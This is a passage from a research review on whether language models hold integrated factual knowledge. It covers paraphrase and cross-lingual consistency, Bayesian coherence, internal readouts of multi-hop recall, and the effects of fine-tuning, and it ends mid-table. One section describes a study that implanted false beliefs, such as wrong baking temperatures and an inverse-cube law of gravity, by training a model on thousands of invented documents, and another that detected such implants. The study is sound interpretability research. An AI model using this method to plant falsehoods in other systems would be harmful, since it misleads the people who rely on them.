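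| ALBERT | 49.8 → 52.1 | 45.8 → 58.8 | 56.3 → 57.5 | 41.4 → 40.5 |

The larger version was more consistent in every model family, but not always for the same reason. In BERT and RoBERTa, consistency rose both on facts the model got right and on facts it got wrong. In ALBERT, it hardly changed in either group. ALBERT's overall score rose mainly because the larger version got more facts right, and models are more consistent on facts they get right.

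Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency of Language Models*, removed ambiguous entries from ParaRel and used it to test four sizes of Meta's first Llama. They also tested Atlas, a small model that looks up 20 passages from Wikipedia before it answers. The last column is calculated from their averages.

| Model | Agreement between wordings | Right in the original wording | Right in every wording | Share of facts right in the original wording that stay right in all |
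|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 7 billion parameters | 67% | 67% | 36% | 54% |
| Llama, 13 billion | 68% | 70% | 39% | 56% |
| Llama, 33 billion | 70% | 75% | 42% | 56% |
| Llama, 65 billion | 71% | 75% | 43% | 57% |
| Atlas, 330 million | 74% | 80% | 42% | 53% |
| Atlas, 880 million | 77% | 81% | 47% | 58% |

Agreement in the Llama models rose by about one percentage point with each doubling in size, and the gains were shrinking. Even at a steady point per doubling, reaching 90% would take another 19 doublings, or a model about 500,000 times as large. The last column hardly rises. More than half of the increase in facts that Llama got right in every wording came from knowing more facts overall.

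The smaller Atlas gave the same answer to different wordings of a question more often than a Llama with about 200 times as many parameters. Without the Wikipedia passages, its consistency fell to 60%. Different wordings tend to retrieve similar passages, so the answers draw on the same text. These passages are the nearest thing in the experiments to a single store of facts, although they lie outside the model's parameters. Even with them, the answers differed for about a quarter of the pairs of wordings.

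Some of the disagreement comes from the test. It counts "Glasgow" and "Scotland" as conflicting birthplaces and uses unnatural English patterns such as "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh". Hagström and colleagues found that these kinds of problems affected every model's consistency, so even a model with fully integrated knowledge might not reach 100%.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested six models from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. Larger models were more accurate and gave more consistent answers when questions were reworded. But their answers still changed often, even when they could reason before answering.

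The results from WikiProfile look better. Calderon and colleagues worded each question in two ways, one close to the Wikipedia sentence and one more natural. They compared the scores in 104 statistical tests, covering 13 models with and without thinking on four pairs of tasks. After they corrected for the number of tests, none showed a significant difference. On average, the models did about as well when a question did not echo the source text.

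However, this doesn't prove that a model gives the same answer to both wordings of a particular fact. Suppose it answers 80 of 100 questions correctly in each wording. It might miss the same 20 both times, or a different 20 each time, in which case it would answer only 60 correctly in both wordings. The tests compared distributions of scores, which would be the same in either case.

Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, propose a measure that does separate these cases. For each problem, let θ be the share of its wordings that a model gets right. The chance that two randomly chosen wordings are both right or both wrong, averaged over all problems, is

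P_C = E[θ² + (1 − θ)²].

A model with 80% accuracy scores 1 for consistency if, on each problem, it gets either every wording right or every wording wrong. If it gets four out of five wordings right on every problem, it scores only 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Srikanth and colleagues found that consistency on common-sense reasoning problems rose sharply with pretraining but not with fine-tuning. Their problems test inference more than stored facts, but the result fits the view that consistency across wordings comes mostly from exposure to a lot of text.

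### Asking in another language

A model's answers in two languages could become more consistent because both draw on the same stored facts, or because the model has learned more facts in each language separately. Suppose it answers correctly for a random 59% of facts in English and an unrelated random 59% in Swahili. It will be right in both languages for 35% of facts. If accuracy later reaches 80% in each language, that figure rises to 64%, even though the two sets of facts are still unrelated.

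*On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) reports higher crosslingual consistency for Google's Gemma model with 12 billion parameters than for the one with 1 billion. The paper attributes the rise to better handling of relations and better retrieval in larger models. That may be right, but higher accuracy alone could also produce a rise of this size.

The paper also found that nearly all the models could match the names of people and places in a fact across languages, often for over 95% of facts. When a model could not match the names, it recalled the fact consistently less than 10% of the time, whatever its size. So a model needs to recognise that two names refer to the same thing, but this is far from enough to make its answers agree across languages.

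*Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* (2025) found that scaling improved consistency across languages only to a limited extent. Larger models did represent the same content more similarly in different languages, but the paper concludes that this similarity may be necessary for consistent answers without being sufficient.

In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), larger models answered more questions correctly, but several with over 20 billion parameters still varied noticeably from one language to another. Smaller models trained specifically on French, German or Italian often did at least as well in that language as in English. What a model can recall in a language therefore seems to depend partly on how much text in that language it was trained on.

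Models store some of the facts they fail to recall. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) found that a model may be able to recall a fact in one language but not in another. Letting models switch between languages while working out an answer raised their consistency by more than the gain in accuracy could explain.

Accuracy and consistency can also respond differently to training. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods of further training on 60,000 facts in 12 languages. Training on correct answers gave the highest accuracy on questions like those in the training data, but not the highest consistency. The method that raised consistency most did not carry over to questions that models answered in their own words. Accuracy figures for many languages are therefore a poor guide to whether a model's answers agree across those languages.

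Larger models clearly recall more facts in each language, but the evidence is mixed on whether they connect those facts better across languages. Comparing a model's wrong answers in different languages would be a useful further test. A model that draws on one store of facts should give the same wrong answer in two languages more often than a model that learned the facts separately in each.

### Probabilities that fit together

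A model's probabilities are coherent if they obey the rules of probability theory. The simplest rule is that the probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to 100%. Suppose a model gives 85% to "Riga is the capital of Latvia" and 45% to "Riga is not the capital of Latvia", a total of 130%. Someone who bet at those odds would pay 85 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true, and 45 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is false. Only one ticket would pay out, so they would spend $1.30, collect $1, and lose 30 cents whether or not the claim is true.

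Another rule, Bayes' theorem, governs how probabilities should change with new evidence. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested it with short passages in which someone names a favourite author. For two possible authors, c₁ and c₂, and a piece of evidence x, they compared

expected update = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

observed update = log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)].

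A coherent model multiplies its odds by the likelihood ratio it assigns to new evidence. Suppose a model initially rates Shakespeare three times as likely as Jane Austen to be a speaker's favorite author, so the odds on Austen are 1 to 3. The prompt then adds that the speaker prefers social observers, a remark the model rates four times as likely from a fan of Austen as from a fan of Shakespeare. The odds should become 4 to 3. If they reach only 2 to 3, the model has doubled the odds instead of quadrupling them, which is half the correct update on a logarithmic scale.

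The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between expected and observed updates, calculated here over 6,460 combinations of options, evidence and context. The table gives results for a smaller and a larger model in each of five families. The last column gives the slope of observed updates against expected ones, which would be 1 in a coherent model.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Coherence coefficient | Slope |
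|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 → 1.61 | 0.477 → 0.595 | 0.351 → 0.329 |
| Pythia | 0.21 → 12.00 | 0.505 → 0.681 | 0.340 → 0.396 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 → 10.31 | 0.594 → 0.688 | 0.295 → 0.352 |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 → 8.03 | 0.658 → 0.739 | 0.381 → 0.457 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 → 14.77 | 0.667 → 0.743 | 0.390 → 0.482 |

Across all the models tested, the coefficient rose with the logarithm of parameter count (r = 0.906). But the coefficient is itself a correlation, so a model that always made exactly half the correct update would get a perfect score. The slopes show that even the largest models in the table moved less than half as far as they should have, so their updates were still far from coherent. In Pythia, the only family the researchers followed through training, the coefficient had no significant trend with the number of training steps.

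This test is related to reversal because it compares how strongly Austen suggests "social observers" with how strongly "social observers" suggests Austen. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues found no gain in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, a result attributed to the reversal curse. Imran and colleagues argue that if the reversal curse were the cause, their own scores should not have risen with model size either. They suspect that the earlier measure, based on the size of the errors, penalised GPT-4 for being more confident. Their result doesn't conflict with the reversal failures on rare facts, since plenty of text must link an author as famous as Austen with her subject matter in both orders.

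Coherence also depends on whether a model can see its earlier answers. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), the probabilities that models gave in separate conversations often broke basic rules, for instance by not adding up to 100%. Stronger models were mostly coherent within one conversation, where they could make each new answer fit the previous ones. A single store of beliefs should produce coherent answers in both settings. When models answered without thinking first, those from every family and release year tested failed to update accurately on new evidence.

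A different study asked whether the way a decision is presented changes what a model does. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave nine models descriptions of patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a party game, and social science experiments. For each case they asked 16 separate questions. Some asked how likely something was, and others asked for a decision under one of three equivalent rules:

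- act if the probability is above 1/(r + 1)
- take a bet that wins r points if the event happens and loses one point if it doesn't
- treat missing a real case as r times as bad as a false alarm.

The bet is worth taking when rp − (1 − p) is above zero, where p is the probability of the event. This is true when p is above 1/(r + 1), the same threshold as in the first rule. When r is 4, a coherent model should act at any probability above 20%, however the question is framed. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the decision was a bet. These framing effects largely disappeared in the strongest models.

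The researchers also used some of a model's answers about each case to estimate a single hidden number, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, and used that number to predict its other answers. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the best models, asking directly for a probability captured over 90% of this predictive power.

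This is strong evidence of consistency across framings, but the comparison ranks models by general capability, so it doesn't isolate the effect of size. All 16 questions about a patient also came with the same medical details, so a model could answer them consistently by interpreting those details the same way each time, even if the facts in its parameters were poorly connected.

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, examined stored facts directly. They tested 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words. To estimate how probable a model considers a statement, they trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state. Their measure of how well a belief P holds up alongside other claims is

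stability(P) = share of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t.

Here x ranges over the other statements in the test that the model does not reject, and t is the lowest probability among the statements it believes. If a model still believes that Oslo is in Norway given 880 of 1,000 other statements, the stability of that belief is 0.88. Typical average stability was 0.88 for city locations, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for definitions.

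They then checked whether the probabilities for P, for x and for "given x, P" were coherent with one another. In the logic they use, "given x, P" is true only when both x and P are true, so it can't be more probable than P alone. A model that gives 90% to P and 92% to "given x, P" breaks this rule, but small changes to both figures would fix it. At most 0.21% of pairs were exactly coherent. The typical change needed to make a pair coherent was 1.5 percentage points per probability for cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for definitions. Some of this incoherence may come from the probe, which estimated the three sets of probabilities separately.

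Dies and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the stability of a model's beliefs and either its parameter count or its number of layers. Several of the smallest models had less stable beliefs about medicines than larger models in the same families, but this pattern was largely absent for definitions.

### Coherence without knowledge

A model can be perfectly consistent and know nothing, like the dummy program that always gave the most common answer on ParaRel. Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, found something similar in real models. They used 204 logic problems, asking separately whether a conclusion followed from the premises and whether its denial did. They added the two probabilities of "yes" to get a commitment score,

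c = p(claim) + p(denial),

and counted a contradiction only to the extent that c was above 1. A model that gives both a probability of 5% has a commitment score of 0.1 and no contradiction.

| Model | Average commitment score | Average contradiction | Problems on which it took a side | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | 1.698 | 0.698 | 79.4% | 34.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.674 | 0.166 | 30.9% | 40.2% |
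| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 0.115 | 0.025 | 7.4% | 38.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.841 | 0.284 | 56.9% | 35.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.529 | 0.131 | 39.6% | 34.4% |

TinyLlama contradicted itself on every problem. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen had the fewest contradictions, but only because it almost never committed to an answer. In both the Qwen and Llama families, the larger model contradicted itself less than the smaller one, but it also committed to an answer less often and was slightly less accurate. Counting only contradictions would therefore have suggested that coherence improves with size.

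The objection applies to some measures more than others. Probability theory requires the probabilities of a claim and its denial to add up to exactly 100%, so giving 5% to each is incoherent, but tests that penalise only totals above 100% miss this. In these logic problems, accepting neither the conclusion nor its denial can be correct, since the premises settle neither in 62 of the 204 problems. But the larger Qwen declined to take a side on over 90% of problems of every kind, so it was not picking out the unsettled ones. A model that gave every such claim and its denial 50% each would still be fully coherent.

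A model without any associations between authors and evidence would not do well on the Bayesian coefficient, because it would have no expected updates for the observed ones to match. Smolin and Wilder could not predict how a model's answers varied if it gave the same answers about every patient. Both tests require the model to have some beliefs, though these could be wrong. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, treating a belief as structured when the model also answers questions about neighbouring facts correctly. WikiProfile's recall test and the count of facts a model gets right in every ParaRel wording also require correct answers, so an ignorant model could not do well on either.

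### Why wording improves more than direction or combination

WikiProfile allows the fairest comparison between wording and direction because it tests the same facts with both reworded and reversed questions. Rewording a question had no significant effect on average scores, while reversing it lowered GPT-5's score by about nine percentage points on facts it had encoded. Failures to combine facts are often more common. The largest Llama 3 failed on around 40% of the questions whose individual steps it could do. These figures show how well models perform on each test, not how fast they are improving, and the slow gains on ParaRel give reason not to assume that size alone solved the problem of wording.

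One likely reason for the difference is that ordinary text often rewords facts. News reports, reference works and fan sites each describe a programme's first broadcast differently. The phrases "premiered on" and "originally aired on" are both used for thousands of programmes, so a model can learn that they are interchangeable and apply this to a programme described in only one way in its training text. But few texts about a celebrity's mother put her name first, and hardly any combine an obscure fact about her with another. Calderon and colleagues similarly conclude that recall remains tied to the conditions in which a fact appeared in training.

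Models may also handle reworded questions better than reversed ones because of how they store facts. A reworded question starts from the same name as the original, so the model can use the link it stored in training, but a reversed question needs the opposite link, which is missing in the reversal theorem. If this is the reason, rewording would be easier than reversal even for a fact that appeared in only one wording.

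Existing experiments don't separate the two explanations. When the largest GPT-3 learned invented facts with the description first, it did well on new wordings but almost never answered reversed questions correctly. Both explanations predict this result, because the training text contained many rewordings of those facts and no reversals. Other experiments, such as the one that added two-step statements about invented people, each support the importance of exposure for only one kind of failure.

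*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) comes closest to testing consistency across wordings directly. It examined whether models answer more consistently across rewordings of a sentence if the sentence was in their training data. The models were no more consistent on these sentences than on ones they had not seen, and most models' answers to different wordings were only weakly related.

This counts against a simple version of the exposure explanation, but the models were small and the sentences described causes and effects. The explanation requires a model to have seen the same fact in many wordings, which is different from having seen a sentence once. None of these studies varied how many rewordings, reversals and combinations of the same facts appeared in the training text to test whether each ability improved with more examples of its own kind.

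## Evidence from model internals and from edited facts

Most of the tests so far measure only a model's answers. Researchers have also examined models' internal computations and edited individual facts to find out how models store them.

### Reading the layers

As a transformer processes a question, it keeps a long list of numbers, called the internal state, for each token, and every layer updates it. After the last layer, the model converts the state into probabilities for the next token. The simplest way to read the state at an earlier layer, known as the logit lens, is to apply the same conversion there. Yang and colleagues used the logit lens to check whether Llama 2 had identified the singer of "Superstition".

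A newer method, Patchscopes, uses the model to describe its own internal states. Researchers write a prompt that lists names with short descriptions (such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East") and ends with the letter x. They then replace the model's internal state at the x with one from a different question. If the model continues by describing John Lennon, for example, the inserted state probably contained enough information to identify him.

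Neither reading proves that the model uses the information. Lennon might be readable from the state during a question about "Imagine" only because the song and the singer so often appear together, while the model gets its answer some other way. Finding nothing is weak evidence that the information is absent, because the state may hold it in a form that the method can't translate. The logit lens, for instance, picks out single tokens, so it has to identify Lennon by "John". A better test is to alter the state and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the state can affect that answer, though the model may handle other questions differently.

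### Two routes to a combined answer

Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens to test whether the bridge entity appears in a model's layers when the model combines facts correctly. They scored each question as 1 divided by the bridge entity's best rank among all possible tokens in any layer, so first place scores 1 and tenth place scores 0.1.

In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3, 82% of the scores were either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so the bridge entity was usually either clearly detectable or almost absent. When the model translated a word's antonym into Spanish, the English antonym appeared first in nearly every case, but a film's director almost never appeared when the model gave the director's birth year.

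The researchers conclude that models have two mechanisms, one that goes through the intermediate step and another that goes directly from the question to the answer. Which mechanism a model used was only weakly related to its accuracy. Across tasks, the bridge entity's score explained 22% of the variation in accuracy (r² = 0.22) in one model and between 8% and 45% in four others. The link might be somewhat stronger, because the analysis left out six of the 18 tasks, on which the model got too few combined answers right to study.

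The arrangement of words inside the model predicted the mechanism much better. A model represents each token as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. For some tasks, the same shift in this space moves every input close to its answer. The better a fixed shift fitted a task, the weaker the signs of a bridge entity (r² = 0.65). Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that pretraining has made some two-step relations as basic to the model as single facts, so it can answer them without splitting them into steps.

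The evidence for the direct route is weaker than that for the other route because it rests on failing to find something. The readings also cover only the first token of each answer, which for a year may be only the first few digits. A film's title could suggest roughly when its director was born, so a model may reach those digits directly but not the full year.

To check the other route, the researchers took the state from a run in which the model was translating a different word's antonym into German and inserted it into the Spanish task. This made the original answer less likely and the Spanish for the other word's antonym more likely, so the model was using the antonym it had found. The effect was smaller for questions about companies and their products.

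Khandelwal and Pavlick expect the step-by-step route to generalise better to new combinations, but they did not test this. They examined the mechanisms in five models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, but did not test whether larger models use the step-by-step route more often. The narrower gap they found in larger models could therefore come from better combination or from more direct routes.

### Whether the facts come in order

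In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) used Patchscopes to find out when each fact appears. They gave six models prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To limit shortcuts, they dropped a prompt if the model still answered "Yoko Ono" without the song title or the words "the performer of".

The bridge entity usually became readable at the end of the song title in the early layers, and the answer became readable at the end of the prompt in later layers. When Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, answered correctly, the bridge entity became readable at layer 8 on average and the answer at layer 17.

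The researchers also examined questions that the models got wrong despite knowing both facts. The bridge entity was readable almost as often as in the successes, but the answer was readable in only 33–65% of the failures, compared with 71–86% of the successes. Like the earlier tests on Llama 2, this suggests that the second step is the weak one. In four of the six models, the bridge entity also appeared later in the failures than in the successes. The researchers suggest that these models identified Lennon too late to use the layers that could have retrieved his wife's name.

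To test this idea, the researchers copied the state from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the model continue from there, so that the state went through some layers a second time. For up to 66% of the failures, some choice of layers produced the right answer. This count is generous because a 32-layer model has nearly 500 pairs of layers, and a failure counted as fixed if any one of them worked. The result shows that the earlier layers could often retrieve the missing fact, which is also why looping might help, but a model has no mechanism for selecting the right pair.

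*Hopping Too Late* covers two model sizes from each of three families, although size was not its focus. The table shows how often the bridge entity was readable.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | When the model answered correctly | When it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7 → 13 | 56% → 49% | 41% → 48% |
| Llama 3 | 8 → 70 | 46% → 63% | 46% → 57% |
| Pythia | 6.9 → 12 | 75% → 73% | 78% → 61% |

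The bridge entity was readable more often in the larger Llama 3 model, and Llama 3 was the only family whose models differed greatly in size. The other two families showed no consistent pattern, and each model was tested on a different selection of questions.

Liu and colleagues found that this sequence breaks down when questions join more facts. They applied Patchscopes to GPT-J and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on questions that the models answered correctly. With two facts, the bridge entity came before the answer, as *Hopping Too Late* had found. With four facts, Llama 3's final answer became readable at the end of the question at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity became readable at the end of the subject's name, at layer 5.6. A model that worked through the facts one at a time would have to reach the first bridge entity before the answer.

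They propose that the early layers use the wording of the question to recall many possibly relevant facts at once, and that later layers select among them. In GPT-J, disrupting the early layers at the last few tokens of the question harmed correct answers more than disrupting them at the subject's name. In Llama 3, the subject's name mattered far more. GPT-J, the weaker model, seems to depend more on the early candidates, but the two models are similar in size, so the difference is little evidence about the effect of parameter count.

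An early answer may also be partly a guess. If a four-fact question asks for a country's official language, "English" is a good candidate before the model has identified the country, and many of these questions seem easy to guess. The finding would then describe how models answer easily guessed questions, and might not apply to how they combine obscure facts. Even so, it agrees with other evidence that models can answer a combined question correctly without going through the bridge entity. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models still answered some combined questions after researchers had removed the first fact.

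### Two entries for one fact

Coda-Forno and colleagues examined the internals of models trained in two ways that overcome the reversal failure. BERT-Large learned to fill in blanks using the words on both sides. Gemma 3 4B learned to predict the next word of a sentence after seeing a copy of it with some words hidden. Most of the facts appeared in both orders in the training data, and the researchers tested the models on facts that had appeared in only one.

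BERT-Large correctly answered 86% of the reverse questions about the invented celebrities from the original reversal experiments, and Gemma answered 45%. When the researchers changed the training to never hide the celebrity's name, both scores fell to zero. The models could name a celebrity such as Daphne Barrington from her film only if training had made them predict names from films, as the theory of reversal predicts.

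The researchers then compared a model's state when it was about to name the film with its state when it was about to name Barrington. If the model used a single entry for both directions, the two states should have resembled each other more than the states for unrelated facts. In both models they remained far apart.

Some standard operation could still turn a fact into its reverse. To test this, the researchers subtracted the second state from the first and trained a simple classifier to tell these differences from the differences between other pairs of facts. For Gemma, the classifier could not distinguish a fact and its reverse from two unrelated facts. For BERT-Large, it mostly confused such pairs with two facts about the same person or thing. The researchers conclude that the models had learned a second entry for the reverse direction, which they could look up independently of the first.

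This evidence is only suggestive. The classifier could detect only linear patterns, so it could have missed a more complicated link. The model was also about to produce a film title in one case and a name in the other, which would make its two internal states differ however it had stored the fact. The study did not compare model sizes, and its pretrained models had only 340 million and 4 billion parameters.

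If the conclusion is right, though, a model can answer correctly in both directions without a shared representation, and the larger Gemma 3 models may simply have stored more facts in both directions. Changing a fact would reveal the difference, because a model that stores the two directions separately could learn the new version in one direction and keep the old version in the other.

### Concepts that several tasks share

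Other studies have found representations that a model uses for more than one purpose. In 2025, Anthropic asked its Claude models for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Researchers can break a model's internal activity down into features, recurring patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept. The same features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages. Together they triggered a feature for largeness, which the model then translated into the language of the question.

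Anthropic did test size in this case, and it reports that larger models share more of this circuitry between languages. It compared Claude 3.5 Haiku with just one smaller, less capable model, so differences in training may explain some of the increase. "Small" and "large" are also among the most common concepts in any language. As in the crosslingual studies, a model can share representations between languages and still give inconsistent answers about particular facts.

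The most direct evidence of sharing comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). The title refers to a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain places it in a shared space that many separate processes can read. The researchers looked for something that plays a similar role in Claude, and took no position on whether Claude experiences anything.

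They improved on the logit lens by measuring how a small change in the state at one layer affects the state at the last layer, now or later in the text:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ).

Here h(ℓ) is the state at layer ℓ, h(final) is the state at the last layer, and the average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts. Combining J(ℓ) with the model's usual conversion into tokens gives a direction for each token, such as "France". Moving the state in that direction makes the model more likely to output "France" at some point. The researchers could measure how much of the "France" direction a state contained and replace it with the same amount of "China".

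Researchers replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representation of France with that of China while the model was answering different questions about France. The same change led it to give China's capital, main language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the answer for the substituted concept in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. The method worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, which the model may represent in some other way.

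The method also worked on bridge entities. Claude normally answers 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, but it answered 6 when the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction. This swap took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers directly, so the "ant" direction was not just encoding the answer 6.

Some tasks don't use this shared space. When the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the shared space, the model identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. It had information about the language in at least two forms, and changing one left the other intact. Egan's chess player, who plays expertly but gives bad advice, has a similar problem. The researchers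 include one-step factual recall among the tasks that don't need the shared space, so a model may answer many simple questions without it.

The tasks here share a way of representing the topic. Replacing "France" with "China" redirects each question to a different country without changing any stored fact about either one. The model could store China's capital, language and continent as three unconnected entries and still pass the test, as long as it could look up all three from "China". The experiments show that models can use one representation for many purposes, which integration probably requires, but they don't show that the facts themselves are connected.

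The study provides limited evidence about the effect of size. On 50 two-fact questions, swapping the bridge entity produced the matching answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Haiku is the smallest of the three, but Anthropic does not publish their parameter counts, and with so few questions the difference could be due to chance.

### Changing one fact

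If a model has one connected body of knowledge, changing a fact should also change whatever follows from it. For example, if someone edits a model to name a different author for *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, the model should then give the new author's birth year when asked when the book's author was born, without further edits.

In 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues built a test on this principle to examine what they called the ripple effects of an edit. The same year, Zexuan Zhong and colleagues created MQuAKE to test whether edited models change their answers to questions that combine several facts. Researchers now also use MQuAKE to study such questions in unedited models. Both tests dealt mainly with short, logical consequences. A model may fail either test because it cannot connect the new fact with its other knowledge, or because the edit changed only its response to certain words.

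*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to separate these causes because it compares different methods of changing the same facts in the same model. The researchers gave Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, 24 false beliefs, such as the belief that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. One method stated the falsehood in the prompt. Another, AlphaEdit, made targeted changes to the parameters thought to hold the fact. The third trained the model on 40,000 invented documents consistent with the false belief, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

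The researchers then tested consequences much less direct than those in the 2023 tests. They asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining equipment. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false belief or the truth.

Surgical editing did badly on all of these tests. It often implanted one aspect or consequence of the false belief without the others, even though the researchers had split each belief into many single-sentence edits. Prompting and training on documents both changed the model's answers to indirect questions, except for the most absurd claims. Under pressure, the prompted model often gave up the belief, while the model trained on documents usually defended it. Letting a similarly trained 32-billion-parameter model think longer, for up to about 1,200 tokens,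 made almost no difference.

Because the same 70-billion-parameter model did well after one kind of training, its failures after surgical editing don't show that it is unable to draw the consequences of a new fact. The failures may still be evidence about how the model stores facts. If it stored the baking temperature in one place and used that for every related answer, a single accurately placed edit should have changed all of those answers. Either the edits missed that place, or the model stores the information in several places and the edits changed only some of them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

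Success with documents is also ambiguous, because the researchers generated them from a detailed description of a world in which the falsehood was true, and this description included some of the falsehood's likely implications. The documents may have mentioned bakery safety at 450°F, in which case the model learned the consequence as a separate fact. Consistent with this, the variety of the documents was a major reason for the method's success, and training on rewordings of the description worked less well. However, some consequences were more remote. For example, a model that had learned a false law of gravity also changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

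A cleaner test would keep all the consequences out of the training documents. Balesni and colleagues came close to this in their experiments joining an invented fact to a real one, where the model usually failed.

Even successful training could leave a model with inconsistent beliefs. The model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used this law to solve physics problems, but when asked to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it correctly called the law false. Apparently the new belief had not replaced the old one, and the model used one or the other depending on the task.

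The researchers also trained classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal state. An ordinary classifier mostly labelled the implanted falsehoods as true and the original facts as false. A stricter one, trained on a smaller model to detect implanted falsehoods, caught most of them but missed the most plausible, such as invented news about recent events. A model seems to absorb a new claim more fully when the claim conflicts with little that the model has already learned. This suggests some connection between facts, although a claim such as the inverse cube law also contradicts many texts that state the correct law directly.

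Slocum and colleagues report that implanted beliefs are deeper in larger models, or at least no shallower. This gives some support to the view that integration improves with scale, but a larger model may simply learn the documents more thoroughly, including any consequences stated in them. To measure integration, a study would have to take only the implanted facts that models of every size give correctly when asked directly, and then count how many unstated consequences each model gets right.

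## What further training and written reasoning add

Successive models usually differ in their further training and in whether they write out their reasoning before answering, as well as in scale. Both changes can help a model combine or reverse facts it already has, without any extra parameters or pretraining text. Some of the progress between generations may therefore come from these changes rather than from scale.

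### Similar knowledge, different training

*Composition Collapse* tests whether a model knows each component fact under several wordings. It also checks that the model answers each component question correctly on its own, and counts a wrong combined answer as a failure only if the model passes both checks.

The paper tested models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on the dates of historical events. Three of them gave stable answers about single facts at almost the same rate, but their developers had trained them differently after pretraining. Alibaba rewarded Qwen3 for correct final answers and trained Qwen2.5 on human ratings, while Nous Research trained DeepHermes 3 to imitate written reasoning. The table's last three columns give the share of combined questions each model got wrong after passing the checks.

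| Model | Stable answers on single facts | Which of two events came first | Other short questions about dates | Short questions on dates and science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 87.7% | 0% (0 of 17) | 0% (0 of 360) | 21% (21 of 100) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.9% | 12% (3 of 25) | 11% (39 of 360) | 27% (26 of 98) |
| DeepHermes 3 8B | 88.0% | 47% (9 of 19) | 16% (59 of 360) | 24% (21 of 88) |

The two-event results, which suggest that later training has a very large effect, come from only 17 to 25 questions per model. With so few, DeepHermes's true failure rate could be from about 24% to 71%, and Qwen3's could be as high as 20%. On the larger set of date questions, DeepHermes failed only 16% of the time. On the mixed set, the three models did about equally badly.

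The results are also uncertain because the language model that graded the answers rejected many correct ones. In a sample that deliberately included many hard-to-grade cases, it accepted 72% of the DeepHermes answers that a person judged correct, but only 24% of the Qwen2.5 ones. One answer from the mixed set, published as a failure, was Qwen3's statement that Yuri Gagarin's flight came after Sputnik 1 and before the moon landing. This is correct, but the answer key listed the Cuban Missile Crisis.

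The two-event questions are also easier than questions with a bridge entity, because the events are more than 50 years apart and a model can recall each date independently. The prompt asked for one to four sentences of reasoning before the answer, so Qwen3's 0% doesn't show that it can combine facts without written reasoning.

### Training on combined questions

The three models had different pretraining too, which could explain some of the differences between them. *Composition Collapse* therefore also trained copies of one model, Qwen2.5, in different ways on the same questions, each involving two or four facts. In a typical four-fact question, the model has to put four events in order.

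Before this training, Qwen2.5 failed on 69.8% of the four-fact questions that passed both checks. Rewarding it for right answers cut the failure rate to 24.5%. Training it to reproduce the right answers cut the rate only to 63.8%, and training it to imitate worked reasoning raised it to 76.9%. Its knowledge of single facts changed by only a few points in each case, so the training method affected its ability to combine facts much more than its knowledge of them.

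The next table shows how well the gains from training with rewards carried over to questions with more facts. The copies in the last two rows also trained for longer.

| Number of facts in the training questions | Failures with 2 facts | 4 facts | 6 facts | 8 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
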